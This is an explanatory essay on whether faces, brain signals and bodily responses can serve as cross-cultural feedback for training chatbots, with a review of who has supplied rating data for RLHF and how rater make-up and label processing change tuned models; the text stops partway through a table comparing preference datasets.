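In 2014, Maria Gendron and colleagues tested how emotion words affect the way people group facial expressions. Americans and Himba people in north-western Namibia sorted photographs of posed expressions into piles by emotion. Without emotion words to guide them, the Americans produced something like the supposedly universal categories and the Himba did not. When the researchers supplied emotion words, both groups came closer to the expected pattern, but large differences between them remained. So the words accounted for some of the agreement earlier researchers had found, though probably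 not all of it.

Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady's 2002 meta-analysis of 97 studies suggests that emotion recognition is partly universal and partly culture-specific. Participants recognised emotions across cultures better than chance, but they were about nine percentage points more accurate with faces and voices from their own national, ethnic or regional group. This *in-group advantage* was smaller between groups with more contact. One explanation is that expressions resemble dialects, which outsiders can mostly follow but sometimes misunderstand.

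Rachael Jack and colleagues (2012) used thousands of computer-generated faces instead of posed photographs. Each face made a random combination of movements, and 15 Western and 15 East Asian observers said which of six emotions, if any, it showed and how strongly. From the answers, the team reconstructed what each observer expected each emotion to look like. The Westerners' expectations formed six distinct clusters. The East Asians' expectations overlapped, especially for surprise, fear, disgust and anger, and relied more on the eyes to convey intensity. Engelmann and Pogosyan (2013), in *Emotion perception across cultures*, note that work by Jack's team also gives universality some support, particularly for happy and sad expressions, which is mildly encouraging for using smiles as a feedback signal.

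These studies are about what viewers see in a face. A camera-based reward depends on the faces people make when they feel something, which Lee and colleagues say researchers have studied far less. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed that evidence in 2019 and concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not often enough for anyone to infer the emotion with confidence. People also scowl when they are not angry, for example when concentrating.

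In the largest study on the other side, published in 2021, Alan Cowen and colleagues used software to find 16 kinds of facial expression in six million online videos from 144 countries, and compared how often each occurred in contexts such as weddings, fireworks and sports. About 70% of the pattern was the same across 12 regions of the world. But nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt, and people may choose to upload moments in which they look the way the occasion demands. The study therefore shows that similar occasions produce similar expressions, but it doesn't establish that similar feelings do.

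### How an audience changes the face

Display rules give a reason to expect that facial expressions may not match feelings. Engelmann and Pogosyan describe an early study in which Ekman showed stressful films to American and Japanese participants and recorded their faces. When participants watched alone, the two groups made similar expressions. With an experimenter in the room, the Japanese participants were more likely to cover negative emotions with a smile, while the Americans tended to keep showing them.

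Paid raters who know that a webcam is recording them may behave more like the participants with an experimenter present. They might smile at a bad answer out of politeness to whoever will watch the recording, and a reward based on smiles would then reinforce that answer. Lee and colleagues report that people who deliberately suppress an expression feel much the same as before, while their bodily arousal rises, so a camera would miss what they feel.

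### What 45,231 reactions revealed

A later study by Cowen's team is more useful to a developer than the 2021 one because the researchers asked people what they felt as well as recording them. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) collected 45,231 reactions to 2,185 short videos of births, funerals, accidents, practical jokes, landscapes and other subjects. Participants watched at home in front of their own webcams, chose from 34 emotion words and rated the intensity of each chosen emotion from 1 to 100. Of the participants, 1,332 answered in English, mostly in North America and Europe, and 61 answered in Japanese.

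After correction for noise, English and Japanese speakers' self-reported responses to the videos correlated above 0.9 for many named emotions, including amusement, fear, interest and sadness. The correlation was 0.74 for valence and −0.07 for arousal, so the videos English speakers found arousing were no more likely than others to arouse Japanese viewers. These results give some support to using emotion words, at least when bilingual researchers translate them carefully and the list is long.

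The arousal result is harder to believe. Japanese and Portuguese viewers ranked groups of animal pictures in the same order for arousal, and listeners in different countries agreed closely about arousal in music. Cowen and colleagues think arousal is a more culture-specific judgment than a named emotion. But they had only 1,797 Japanese ratings of valence and arousal for 2,185 videos, fewer than one per video, and the translated question may have meant something slightly different. This study alone is not enough to conclude that arousal ratings are useless across cultures.

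American annotators labelled the emotions they saw in every two-second segment of the facial reactions. Software trained on ratings by English speakers in India also scored the faces. The labels and scores together gave 102 numbers for each reaction, which a statistical model used to predict how people in the same country had felt, on average, about the video.

A single face was a poor guide to that average. One American's reaction captured 14.5% of the relevant variation in expression, and one Japanese participant's reaction captured 3.1%. Averaging over many viewers helps, because individual quirks cancel out. If one face captures a share $q$ of the variation, then by the formula that Cowen and colleagues use, $N$ faces capture

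$$\frac{Nq}{Nq + 1 - q}$$

To capture 80%, a developer would need about 24 American or 125 Japanese viewers per video. Recording the same number of viewers in each country would therefore give a much noisier signal for Japan, and a developer might mistake the noise for indifference.

The study estimates that, with very large panels, average expressions would predict average feelings with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. The Japanese figure extrapolates far beyond the data, which averaged only 5.6 Japanese reactions per video. By the same formula, that many reactions capture about 15% of the variation.

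### Moving a model from one country to another

Cowen and colleagues then trained a model to predict reported feelings from faces in one country and applied it to faces in the other. They did this first with the raw measurements and then after *normalising* them, by subtracting each country's average for each kind of expression and dividing by that country's standard deviation for it. The table gives the correlations between predicted and reported feelings.

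| Faces tested | Model trained in the other country, raw | Same model, normalised | Model trained in the same country |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Japan | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The American model failed in Japan before normalisation, but afterwards it achieved most of the performance of a Japanese model. It had failed mainly because expressions of amusement, disgust, joy and romance were more than 60% stronger in North America and Europe than in Japan. The facial movements that went with each feeling were similar in the US and Japan, with a correlation of 0.84 between the two countries' patterns.

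Cowen and colleagues take this as evidence that expressions mean much the same thing in both cultures and differ mostly in strength. The data support this interpretation for these two countries. Normalisation made almost no difference among the United States, Canada, Britain, Poland, Portugal and the rest of Europe, so a developer who tested a model only in those places would have had no warning that it would fail in Japan.

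The difference in strength matters even if software reads every face correctly. Suppose a developer averages raw smiles over two equally large groups. Group A prefers the excited reply and group B prefers the calm one by the same amount, but A's smiles are 60% stronger. If B's change in smiling counts as 1, the average favours the excited reply by $(1.6 - 1)/2 = 0.3$. The more expressive group determines the result even though the users are evenly split. Normalising within each group would restore the tie, as long as both groups reacted to the same replies and felt equally strongly. If B cared less, the correction would exaggerate B's preference.

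Nationality is also a poor guide to how any one person will react. When the team predicted people's feelings from their own faces, 70% of the variation that faces explained was unique to the individual. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the rest. In the text, 24% was shared between the two countries and 6% was shared only within a country, but a figure caption gives 19% and 11%. With either set of figures, differences between individuals were far larger than differences between the countries.

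### How far to trust the result

The Japanese data in the comparison come from 61 people, who each watched 274 videos on average. That produced thousands of reactions, but 61 people are too few to show how much Japanese people vary. Other populations are barely represented, with ten participants from Nigeria and six from India, so we cannot tell from these data how, if at all, to correct readings of their facial expressions.

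The participants were also told "Use your face expressively" and asked to react so that others could understand their feelings. The researchers added these instructions because some people in pilot versions said they had suppressed their reactions. A rater at work would not normally be told this. Without the instructions, the gap in intensity between the two countries could be larger or smaller, and faces would probably reveal less in both.

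The choice of annotators may matter too. Engelmann and Pogosyan report that when an expression was weak, Japanese viewers judged that the person felt more than the face showed, while American viewers did not. American annotators could therefore miss feeling in a faint Japanese smile. Cowen and colleagues confirmed that faces in North America and Europe physically moved more, so the annotators' perception does not fully explain the difference in intensity. But they accept that Japanese annotators might have noticed kinds of expression that the English labels left out.

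Several of the researchers, including Cowen, worked for Hume AI, and others worked for Google. Hume AI sells scores for up to 48 expressions from images or live video through its *Expression Measurement API*, so it benefits if customers believe that faces can be read across cultures. Cowen moved to Google DeepMind in January 2026, according to eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026). The findings may still be right, but an independent replication with several hundred Japanese participants would be stronger evidence than another analysis of the same recordings.

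### Errors within one country

Even within a single population, facial expressions reflect some feelings much better than others. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, showed joyful, sad, frightening and neutral clips to 148 Korean adults and analysed their faces with commercial software. Its measurements matched participants' self-reports well for joy, but weakly or not at all for sadness. A developer could reasonably use smiles to find replies that amuse Koreans, but the absence of sad faces would not show that a reply saddened nobody.

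Women smiled more than men at the joyful clips but reported about the same amount of joy. They reported more sadness than men at the sad clips, but their facial expressions showed no corresponding difference. Even if normalised by country, a reward based on smiles would therefore give extra weight to women's enjoyment, and one based on frowns would miss some of their sadness.

The software misclassified some people's resting faces, labelling the shape of their eyebrows or their make-up as sadness, naturally large eyes as fear, and the shape of their lips as disgust. Choi and colleagues excluded seven people with abnormally high readings after checking the recordings by hand. If features like these are more common in one population than in another, differences in anatomy or fashion could appear as differences in emotion. Measuring each expression against the same person's average, as Jaques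 and colleagues did, should remove much of this problem.

The safest way to use a camera is therefore to compare each person's reactions to two replies, then average the results over many people. The developer should also ask some people in every population what they felt, and check that changes in their faces predict their answers. The developer should not use faces to reward an AI system in any population where this check fails.

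### When raters are workers

European Union law may prohibit developers from collecting this signal. Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, which include facial movements. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

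The ban probably covers paid raters, even though they often work from home and many are self-employed. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret "workplace" broadly, to include virtual spaces and self-employed people who carry out tasks for an organisation. The Act does not list consent as an exception. It does exempt systems developed and used solely for scientific research, but a company that records raters to train a commercial chatbot should not count on that exemption without legal advice.

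Software that detects a smile falls outside the Act's definition of emotion recognition unless someone uses the smile to infer an emotion. A developer might argue that a system like EMPATHIC, which maps facial features directly to reward, does not infer emotion. That argument is risky if the reward works only because smiles indicate pleasure.

The ban does not cover customers outside work and education, but the Act still classes emotion recognition as high-risk when used on them. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, so developers need to check which dates apply. The legislators justify the ban in the Act's preamble partly on the ground that emotional expression varies across cultures and situations, and even within one person. Developers can still ask their raters how a reply made them feel.

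## Brain and body responses as a feedback signal

People can choose their words and partly control their faces, but they have much less control over their brain activity or heart rate. A developer might therefore hope to use sensors to record how raters everywhere react, whatever their display rules or response styles.

Besides fMRI and EEG, researchers can use functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS). It shines light into the head, usually from a cap or headband, and estimates blood oxygen near the brain's surface from the light that returns. EEG, which records from the scalp, times brain activity precisely but locates its source only roughly. Raters could wear EEG or fNIRS equipment at a desk, and AI researchers have experimented with both. But much of the research on culture has used fMRI, which requires people to lie in a scanner.

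### Training agents from brain signals

Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, tested whether fNIRS could reveal how well an AI agent was performing while a person watched it. The Tufts University team recruited 25 people aged 19 to 27. In some sessions, participants watched software operate a simulated robot arm, a lunar lander or the bird in the game Flappy Bird, and the software was sometimes deliberately made to perform badly. In other sessions, they operated the agent themselves. Because blood flow lags behind brain activity, the team cut the recordings into windows of about five to seven seconds. They then trained models to estimate the agent's performance from each window.

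They scored the models with F1, which combines precision $P$ (how many of the windows given a label deserved it) and recall $R$ (how many of the windows that deserved the label received it):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A perfect model scores 1. The table averages the scores over the six combinations of task and role.

| Levels of performance to tell apart | Guessing | People the model was trained on | New people | New people, after tuning |
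|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Three | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

For new people, the models did no better than guessing. Santaniello and colleagues then tuned them on about 20% of each new person's data and report relative F1 gains of 17% with two levels and 41% with three, from a very low starting point. For two levels, the averages in the table imply a gain of about 13% rather than 17%, and the tuned models were still only slightly better than a coin toss.

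Other models estimated how far the agent's actions were from ideal ones. They explained about 80% of the variation for people whose data they had been trained on. For new people, in the condition where tuning helped most, they explained 1% before tuning and 23% after. The 80% figure may be too high because neighbouring windows overlapped. If some fell in the training data and others in the test data, a model could do well by recognising a stretch of recording it had already seen.

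The participants were all young adults who had responded to flyers from one university. If a model cannot transfer between these participants, a developer has no reason to expect it to transfer between countries.

In a follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used brain recordings from 21 people to help train a simulated robot arm. Adding the brain signal to the robot's reward, which is where RLHF uses human feedback, made little or no difference. The robot learned faster when the signal adjusted its estimates of how much reward each action would eventually bring. This benefit shrank when the team deliberately added errors to the decoded signal, which suggests that it came from the brain data. But the decoder had been trained on data from the same pool of people, so the experiment did not test whether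 it would work on new people.

EEG offers a faster signal, the *error-related potential*, which appears when someone notices a mistake. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, used a model to estimate the probability $p$ that an observer had perceived an error, and gave a simulated robot arm the reward

$$r = 1 - p$$

The robot performed about as well as one trained with a detailed hand-written reward, even though the model could barely detect errors in some people's EEG. But the reward also included signals such as task success and collisions, so the robot did not learn from brain activity alone. The recordings came from 12 people who had earlier watched a real robot, so their brain activity was not a response to the simulated one. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) also reports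 faster learning on a robot-arm task, and the benefit depended on how heavily the researchers weighted the brain signal.

None of these studies compared cultural groups. The evidence on culture comes from psychology experiments with quite different tasks.

### Smiles, money and praise

For *Neural evidence for cultural differences in the valuation of positive facial expressions*, Park, Tsai and colleagues (2016) scanned the brains of 19 European American and 19 Chinese women, all students in the San Francisco Bay Area, while they looked at computer-generated faces. The faces had either broad, "excited" smiles or "calm" expressions, with a slight smile or none. The team focused mainly on the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that becomes more active when people expect a reward. It responded less to excited faces than to calm ones in the Chinese women, and about equally to both in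 the European American women.

The scans showed similar responses to excited faces in both groups, so they give no evidence that the European Americans found those faces more rewarding than the Chinese women did. The groups differed in how they responded to excited faces compared with calm ones. The size of this difference is probably exaggerated, because the team measured it at spots where a search of the whole brain had already found a group difference.

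An average of nearly two years later, 29 of the women chose between pairs of the faces. Those whose ventral striatum had responded more to excited faces tended to choose them more often, but the correlation was only 0.35, so the scans accounted for about 12% of the variation in choices. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly. Park and colleagues also gave the choices to 93 students who had not been scanned. European Americans picked the excited face 62% of the time and Hong Kong Chinese 50%, a significant difference. A developer who wanted to know which faces people preferred would have learned more from this test than from the scans.

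Blevins, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural variation in neural responses to social but not monetary reward outcomes*, scanned 26 European American and 27 Chinese participants during tasks in which they could earn money or see a smiling face. The nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, responded more to excited smiles in the European Americans. The groups did not differ in their responses to receiving money. Blevins and Tsai add that the groups did not differ in their responses to angry faces either, so European Americans did not simply have stronger brain responses to everything.

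These results might suggest comparing each person's response to a chatbot's reply with their response to a fixed sum of money, but money does not motivate everyone equally. In *A cross-cultural comparison of intrinsic and extrinsic motivational drives for learning*, Chinese students remembered fewer objects than Dutch students without payment but just as many with it, so payment made more difference to the Chinese students. The approach does have some support from Ohnishi, Sugawara and colleagues (2025), who found the usual reward-region responses to money in 14 Japanese participants in *Neural mechanisms underlying reward processing and social cognition*, though they had no comparison group.

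The brain's response to earning money also depends on who receives it. Blevins and Tsai describe a 2010 study in which White American adolescents' reward regions responded more when they earned money for themselves than for their families. Latino adolescents' responses were similar in both cases or stronger for their families. A developer who used money as the standard of comparison would therefore have to decide who receives it.

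Praise may be closer to what a chatbot offers than smiles or money are. In *Cultural influences on social feedback processing of character traits* (Korn, Fan and colleagues, 2014), groups of five strangers played Monopoly for 75 minutes and rated one another's characters. Later, 27 German and 28 Chinese participants were scanned in Berlin while they saw what they believed were the other players' ratings of them. Favourable ratings produced similar reward-related brain responses in both groups. The Chinese participants changed their ratings of themselves more after seeing the feedback, and the Germans showed larger changes in the medial prefrontal cortex, which is involved in thinking about oneself. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in reward responses, but the similarity it found is a reason not to assume that the result for smiles applies to compliments.

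### When the outcome affects someone else

EEG sometimes reveals a difference that people do not report. People show a brain response called *error-related negativity* within about a tenth of a second of making a mistake, and it tends to be larger when the mistake matters more to them. Blevins and Tsai describe a 2014 experiment by Shinobu Kitayama and Jiyoung Park, in which European American and Asian students in the United States earned points for themselves or for a close friend. The groups performed equally well and reported being equally engaged. But European Americans' error response was larger when they played for themselves, while Asians' responses were the same in both cases. The gap was smaller among students who valued interdependence more.

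This is the best evidence here that a brain signal can add to what a questionnaire measures. It also suggests a complication for training robots with error signals. If an observer's response to a robot's mistake works in a similar way, its strength may depend on whom the robot is helping, and the size of that effect may differ between groups. The robot studies did not test this.

The experiment also does not show that Asians respond equally to everyone's outcomes. In *The Motivational Hierarchy between the Personal Self and Close Others*, Chinese participants gambled on behalf of different people. Their brain response to winning was equally large for themselves and their parents, smaller for friends, and smallest for strangers.

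A cultural difference can reverse depending on the relationship between the people shown. *Culture and neuroscience* (2022) compared Japanese and European Canadians on the N400, an EEG response to things that do not fit their context. Only the Japanese showed this response to a mismatch between someone's emotion and the social context when the people shown were acquaintances, and only the European Canadians did when the people shown were in a close relationship. A single correction for Japanese participants would make one of these comparisons worse.

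### Suppressed feelings and suppressed signals

People who tone down their emotions to follow display rules may change their brain responses as well as what they show, so a brain sensor may not avoid the effects of those rules.

In 2013, Asuka Murata, Jason Moser and Kitayama showed unpleasant pictures to European Americans and East Asians, and asked them to either respond naturally or suppress their emotions. They measured the *late positive potential*, an EEG response that is larger for emotional pictures. Both groups responded strongly at first. From about 0.8 seconds after the picture appeared, suppression reduced the response in East Asians but not in European Americans. If this happens outside the laboratory, a sensor would underestimate the initial reactions of raters who habitually control their feelings, much as a camera does.

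Ryan Hampton and colleagues did not find the same effect in 2021. Their Chinese participants showed no significant change when they tried to suppress or strengthen their responses. European Americans and Mexicans could strengthen theirs, and Mexicans could also dampen their responses to pleasant pictures. A 2019 study found that suppression reduced the late positive potential only among Asian Americans who scored high in interdependence, so the mix of participants might explain some of the disagreement. Blevins and Tsai call the evidence mixed on whether East Asians suppress emotion more effectively.

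The wording of the instructions can also produce what looks like a cultural difference. Suppression increased activity in the amygdala, a region that responds to emotionally important things, in an American study but decreased it in a Japanese one. But the Americans had to hide their outward expressions, while the Japanese had to "try to remain calm" and reduce the feeling itself.

Even what people read beforehand may affect their brain responses. *Distinct effects of self-construal priming on empathic neural responses* (2014) prompted participants to think of themselves as independent or interdependent before they saw pictures of painful events. The interdependent prompt weakened an early brain response to pain among Chinese participants, and the independent prompt weakened it among Westerners. A developer using brain signals would therefore still have to pilot the rating instructions in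 every population.

### Heart rate and skin conductance

Wristbands can measure heart rate and skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly. The best-known cross-cultural study is by Robert Levenson, Paul Ekman and colleagues (1992), who worked with 46 Minangkabau men in West Sumatra, Indonesia. Minangkabau culture strongly discourages public displays of negative emotion. The researchers told the men which facial muscles to move, without naming an emotion, so that they formed expressions associated with anger, fear, disgust and other emotions.

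The men's bodily responses resembled those of Americans who had done the same task. In both groups, for example, heart rate rose more with angry and fearful faces than with disgusted ones. But the Minangkabau men were much less likely than the Americans to report feeling the matching emotion. The researchers suggested that the Minangkabau see emotions as something that happens between people, so they would not count a racing heart as anger without a social situation.

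The study is good evidence that some bodily responses are similar in very different cultures, but weaker evidence that the body reveals a universal emotion beneath people's reports. The psychologist Frans Boiten argued in 1996 that some of these facial expressions are harder to make than others, and that the effort explains much of the difference in heart rate. A 2018 meta-analysis of about 200 studies by Erika Siegel and colleagues found that bodily responses varied so much within each emotion that no pattern reliably identified anger, fear or any other emotion.

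Skin conductance has an even more basic limitation for a developer comparing replies, because it mostly tracks arousal and is a poor measure of valence, or whether the feeling is pleasant. An enthusiastic reply to someone who has passed an exam could raise skin conductance whether the user is delighted or irritated by it. A system that treated higher skin conductance as approval would then learn to be enthusiastic in both cases.

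### Inferring a feeling from brain activity

*Reverse inference* means concluding that someone had a particular feeling or thought because a particular brain region became active. It is risky because most regions contribute to many mental processes. If activity is $L$ times as likely when people experience reward as when they do not, and the probability of reward was $\pi$ before the scan, the probability after seeing the activity is

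$$\frac{\pi L}{\pi L + 1 - \pi}$$

Park and colleagues checked their interpretation against Neurosynth, a database of published brain scans. For the spot in the ventral striatum, it gave a probability of 0.88 that a study reporting activity there was about reward. Neurosynth normally starts from even odds ($\pi = 0.5$), so 0.88 implies that $L$ is about 7. If only one situation in five involved reward, the same activity would imply about a 65% probability of reward. The database also counts words in papers, which are only a rough guide to what the participants experienced.

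Amygdala activity is even harder to interpret. Derntl, Habel and colleagues (2012), in *Culture but not gender modulates amygdala activation during explicit emotion recognition*, asked 24 Asian exchange students in Austria and 24 European students to identify emotions on White faces. In a planned test of the amygdala, the Asian students responded more strongly (p = 0.004). A broader search of the scanned area found no group differences after correction for the number of places tested. The planned test is still evidence, but the result is fragile.

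Derntl and colleagues suggest that the Asian students had stronger amygdala responses because the faces were less familiar to them, or because they were motivated to learn the expressions of their host country. The Asian students identified 77% of the emotions correctly and the Europeans 91%, and students who had been in Europe longer had weaker amygdala responses. Unfamiliarity fits these results at least as well as dislike does, but software that interpreted amygdala activity as dislike would have recorded that the Asian students disliked the faces more.

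Language can also influence brain measures. In *Language access differentially alters functional connectivity during emotion perception across cultures*, Leshin, Carter and colleagues (2024) showed disgusted and angry faces to 21 White Americans and 15 Chinese participants who had grown up in China and spoke excellent English. An English emotion word sometimes appeared before the face. The word "disgust" changed how activity in a language-related region was linked to activity elsewhere in the brain, but only in the Chinese group. The word "anger" had no such effect in either group. The study is small and preliminary, but it suggests that labels on a screen can affect a brain signal even when nobody has to answer a question.

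### Who ends up in the scanner

Scanning is expensive, so samples are small. Blevins and Tsai report that some early studies had as few as ten participants. With $n$ people in each of two groups, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about

$$2.8\sqrt{2/n}$$

standard deviations. That is 0.91 for 19 people per group and 0.76 for 27. The gap between European Americans and East Asians in how much they said they valued excitement was 0.32 standard deviations. To detect a brain difference of that size reliably, researchers would need about 150 people per group. With 19, they would have roughly one chance in six, and any significant result would have to be at least twice as large as the true difference. The published differences may therefore be real but smaller than they look.

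The people who agree to a scan can also differ from everyone else. In some early studies, the Stanford researchers noticed that many of their Chinese participants valued excitement as much as the European Americans did. After talking to these participants, they learned that the Chinese students willing to enter the scanner were less afraid of it and were the ones who valued excitement most. In later studies, the researchers gave people more information about safety and translated the recruitment materials.

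This kind of selection could badly distort feedback about an excited and a calm reply. Suppose that 20% of a population prefer the excited reply, and that they are three times as likely as the others to volunteer for a scan. Among the volunteers, the share who prefer it is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 3}{0.2 \times 3 + 0.8} = 43\%$$

Even a perfect brain sensor would then report more than twice the true figure.

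Many of the participants were also living abroad. Researchers like to use the same scanner for both groups, so a Chinese sample often consists of students who chose to study in the United States or Europe and may have adapted since arriving. Korn and colleagues partly addressed this by also running the behavioural part of their experiment on Germans and Chinese in Beijing, but they scanned people only in Berlin.

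Developers could take portable EEG or fNIRS equipment to people's home countries, but the equipment can also narrow the sample. Dark, dense hair and melanin absorb the light that fNIRS uses, and standard EEG electrodes often make poor contact through coarse or tightly curled hair. E. Kate Webb and colleagues warned in 2022 that such problems lead neuroscientists to exclude people, particularly Black participants. Developers should therefore report how many recordings failed in each population.

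### Are brain signals culture-free?

Habits such as avoiding the ends of a scale affect brain signals less than they affect ratings, but the brain responses themselves can differ between cultures, as they did for excited smiles and for mistakes made on a friend's behalf.

Training a decoder is a further problem because it requires labeled examples. In the fNIRS studies, the labels came from comparing the agent's actions with those of near-optimal programs, and Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that these labels may not match what the observer thought. Such a mismatch is tolerable when a robot has to put a cube in the right place. But there is no near-optimal program for congratulating someone on an exam, so a developer would have to ask raters which reply they preferred. If some raters chose the calm reply out of modesty, the decoder would learn to predict those answers.

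European law may also restrict this kind of feedback. The AI Act's ban on inferring workers' emotions from biometric data covers physiological characteristics as well as faces, so using a headband instead of a webcam would not necessarily avoid the ban.

Brain measures are more useful for studying why groups differ than for scoring replies. A developer who suspects that politeness explains a gap between countries could record a small panel in each one and see whether the brain signal follows the choices people make in private. To train a reward model, the developer would do better to spend the same money on more raters and a more private way for them to answer.

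## Recruiting raters and choosing what they compare

Hiring more raters improves a reward model only if the new raters include kinds of people missing from the existing pool. Even then, their choices reveal a disagreement only if the replies they compare differ on the disputed point, so a developer has to sample both people and replies.

### Who has supplied the feedback

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model and the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. It favoured applicants whose judgments agreed with those of its own researchers. In a survey that 19 of the contractors answered, Filipinos and Bangladeshis each outnumbered Americans, so the pool was not simply Western. But selecting for agreement with the researchers tends to exclude people who see things differently, wherever they live.

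In the same year, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, instead chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model and did not screen them for agreement, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). The pool was still narrow. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) note in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that it had 115 people and that 28 of them made most of the choices. The published data contain about 169,000 comparisons, so those 28 must have made more than 3,000 each on average. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reports that Anthropic's early raters lived in the United States, that 68% were White and that most had degrees.

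Outsiders know much less about today's raters. Chalkidis examined what five companies had published about six families of models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. The documents mostly described the raters' task and gave few details about how the companies chose and trained raters or how the raters' backgrounds might have affected the data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that every company in its first edition, in 2023, was opaque about data labour.

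Anthropic still disclosed little about its raters in December 2025. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gave the company no credit for disclosing the sources of its human-generated data, the instructions to workers, or the workers' pay and location. Anthropic said that it hires people through data-work platforms to choose between outputs, but it treated details of its suppliers as proprietary, so nobody outside the company can check whether those people resemble Claude's users.

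Developers also increasingly have another AI model make the comparisons by following written principles. This reduces the need for raters, but it gives whoever writes the principles as much influence over the result as a narrow pool of raters would have.

### Training on one group's feedback

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how much the make-up of the rater pool matters. They recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants; 563 lived in the United States and 525 in Germany. Each person read five prompts with a chatbot's replies and rated every reply for toxicity, sensitivity, stereotypical bias, helpfulness and emotional awareness, meaning how well the model recognised and considered the user's emotions. This produced 27,375 ratings.

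All the prompts concerned gender, and some were openly hostile to women. The replies came from a model without safety training. The team sometimes instructed it to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person. This made the material more divisive than ordinary conversation. The table shows every statistically significant difference between groups.

| Raters compared | Quality rated | Odds ratio |
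|---|---|---|
| Men with women | Toxicity | 0.82 |
| Men with women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 |
| Conservatives with liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 |
| Conservatives with liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 |
| Black with White raters | Emotional awareness | 1.44 |
| Black with White raters | Sensitivity | 1.58 |
| Ages 51–60 with 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and a higher number means the first group tended to give higher ratings. Ali and colleagues describe the 0.82 as men rating replies "18% less toxic", which is easy to misread. If 50% of women agreed that a reply was toxic, an odds ratio of 0.82 implies that about 45% of comparable men would. If 50% of White raters found a reply emotionally aware, about 59% of Black raters would. The team tested 70 differences, so three or four would probably have looked significant by chance. The results for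 Black raters are strong enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance, but the result for conservatives and emotional awareness (p = 0.01) is less secure.

The team then tuned seven open models on one group's feedback at a time, using equal numbers of ratings from each group. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives', and models tuned on White raters' feedback scored 4.7 points higher than those tuned on Black raters'. Models tuned on women's feedback scored 3.4 points lower on toxicity than those tuned on men's.

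Black and conservative raters saw more emotional awareness in the replies, yet models trained on their feedback scored lower on it. Perhaps more generous raters accept replies that others would reject, and the model learns less from their ratings. But the results also depend on how GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness, which the team checked against only two experts on 50 replies. The team did not ask Black or conservative users which model made them feel better understood. The experiment shows that changing the raters changes the model, but it does not show whose feedback makes a better one.

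### Scales and disagreement mattered more

How the team processed the ratings had a larger effect than the choice of group. The next table shows how much each method reduced toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the untuned models.

| How the team prepared the ratings | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating, five-point scale | 0.242 |
| Kept every rating, three-point scale | 0.225 |
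| Kept every rating, two-point scale | 0.198 |
| Averaged the ratings of each reply | 0.229 |
| Took the majority rating | 0.158 |
| Took one rater's answer at random | 0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 8.4 points more than majority voting did, which is more than twice the difference between women's and men's feedback. It also gave the models about three times as many training examples, because each reply had about three raters. The extra examples are probably not the main reason it worked, since averaging, which leaves only one label per reply, did almost as well.

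The test may have put majority voting at a disadvantage, because three people using a five-point scale often give three different answers, and the team broke such ties at random. Not surprisingly, majority voting did little better than picking one rater. Its disadvantage might shrink with 20 raters per reply. The comparison of scales has a weakness too, because the team created the shorter scales by merging five-point answers instead of asking people again, and the two-point version dropped neutral answers. Still, storing every rater's original answer is easy, and a developer can always simplify the data later.

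### Why nationality is not enough

Raters in Germany and the United States did not differ significantly on any of the five ratings. Ali and colleagues did not tune separate models by country, so the differences of 3.4 to 5.0 points are not evidence of how feedback from different countries affects a model.

The study also could not rule out moderate national differences. For toxicity, the figures in its supplement imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.80 to 1.07 for the German odds ratio. That range includes a gap as large as the one between men and women. For emotional awareness, the interval is about 0.93 to 1.25. Both countries are rich and Western, so the result is weak evidence about Japan or Nigeria. The study does suggest that a developer who balances a rater pool only by country may miss larger differences within each country.

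A narrow pool of raters may sometimes do little harm. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters picked the better course of action in a range of scenarios, and their general inclinations were consistent across nationalities, ages and genders. But groups with similar averages can still make opposite choices in particular scenarios, and a developer can't learn whether groups agree without including them.

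### Datasets with a wider range of raters

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released the PRISM dataset in 2024 to widen the range of people whose preferences researchers could study. Meta's Community Alignment dataset (Zhang and colleagues) followed in 2025. In *PLURAL* (2026), Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues built a dataset of artificial preferences from real people's survey answers.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment | PLURAL |
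|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 raters | 3,603 raters | 2,000 survey respondents |
| Countries | 75 | 5 | 20 |
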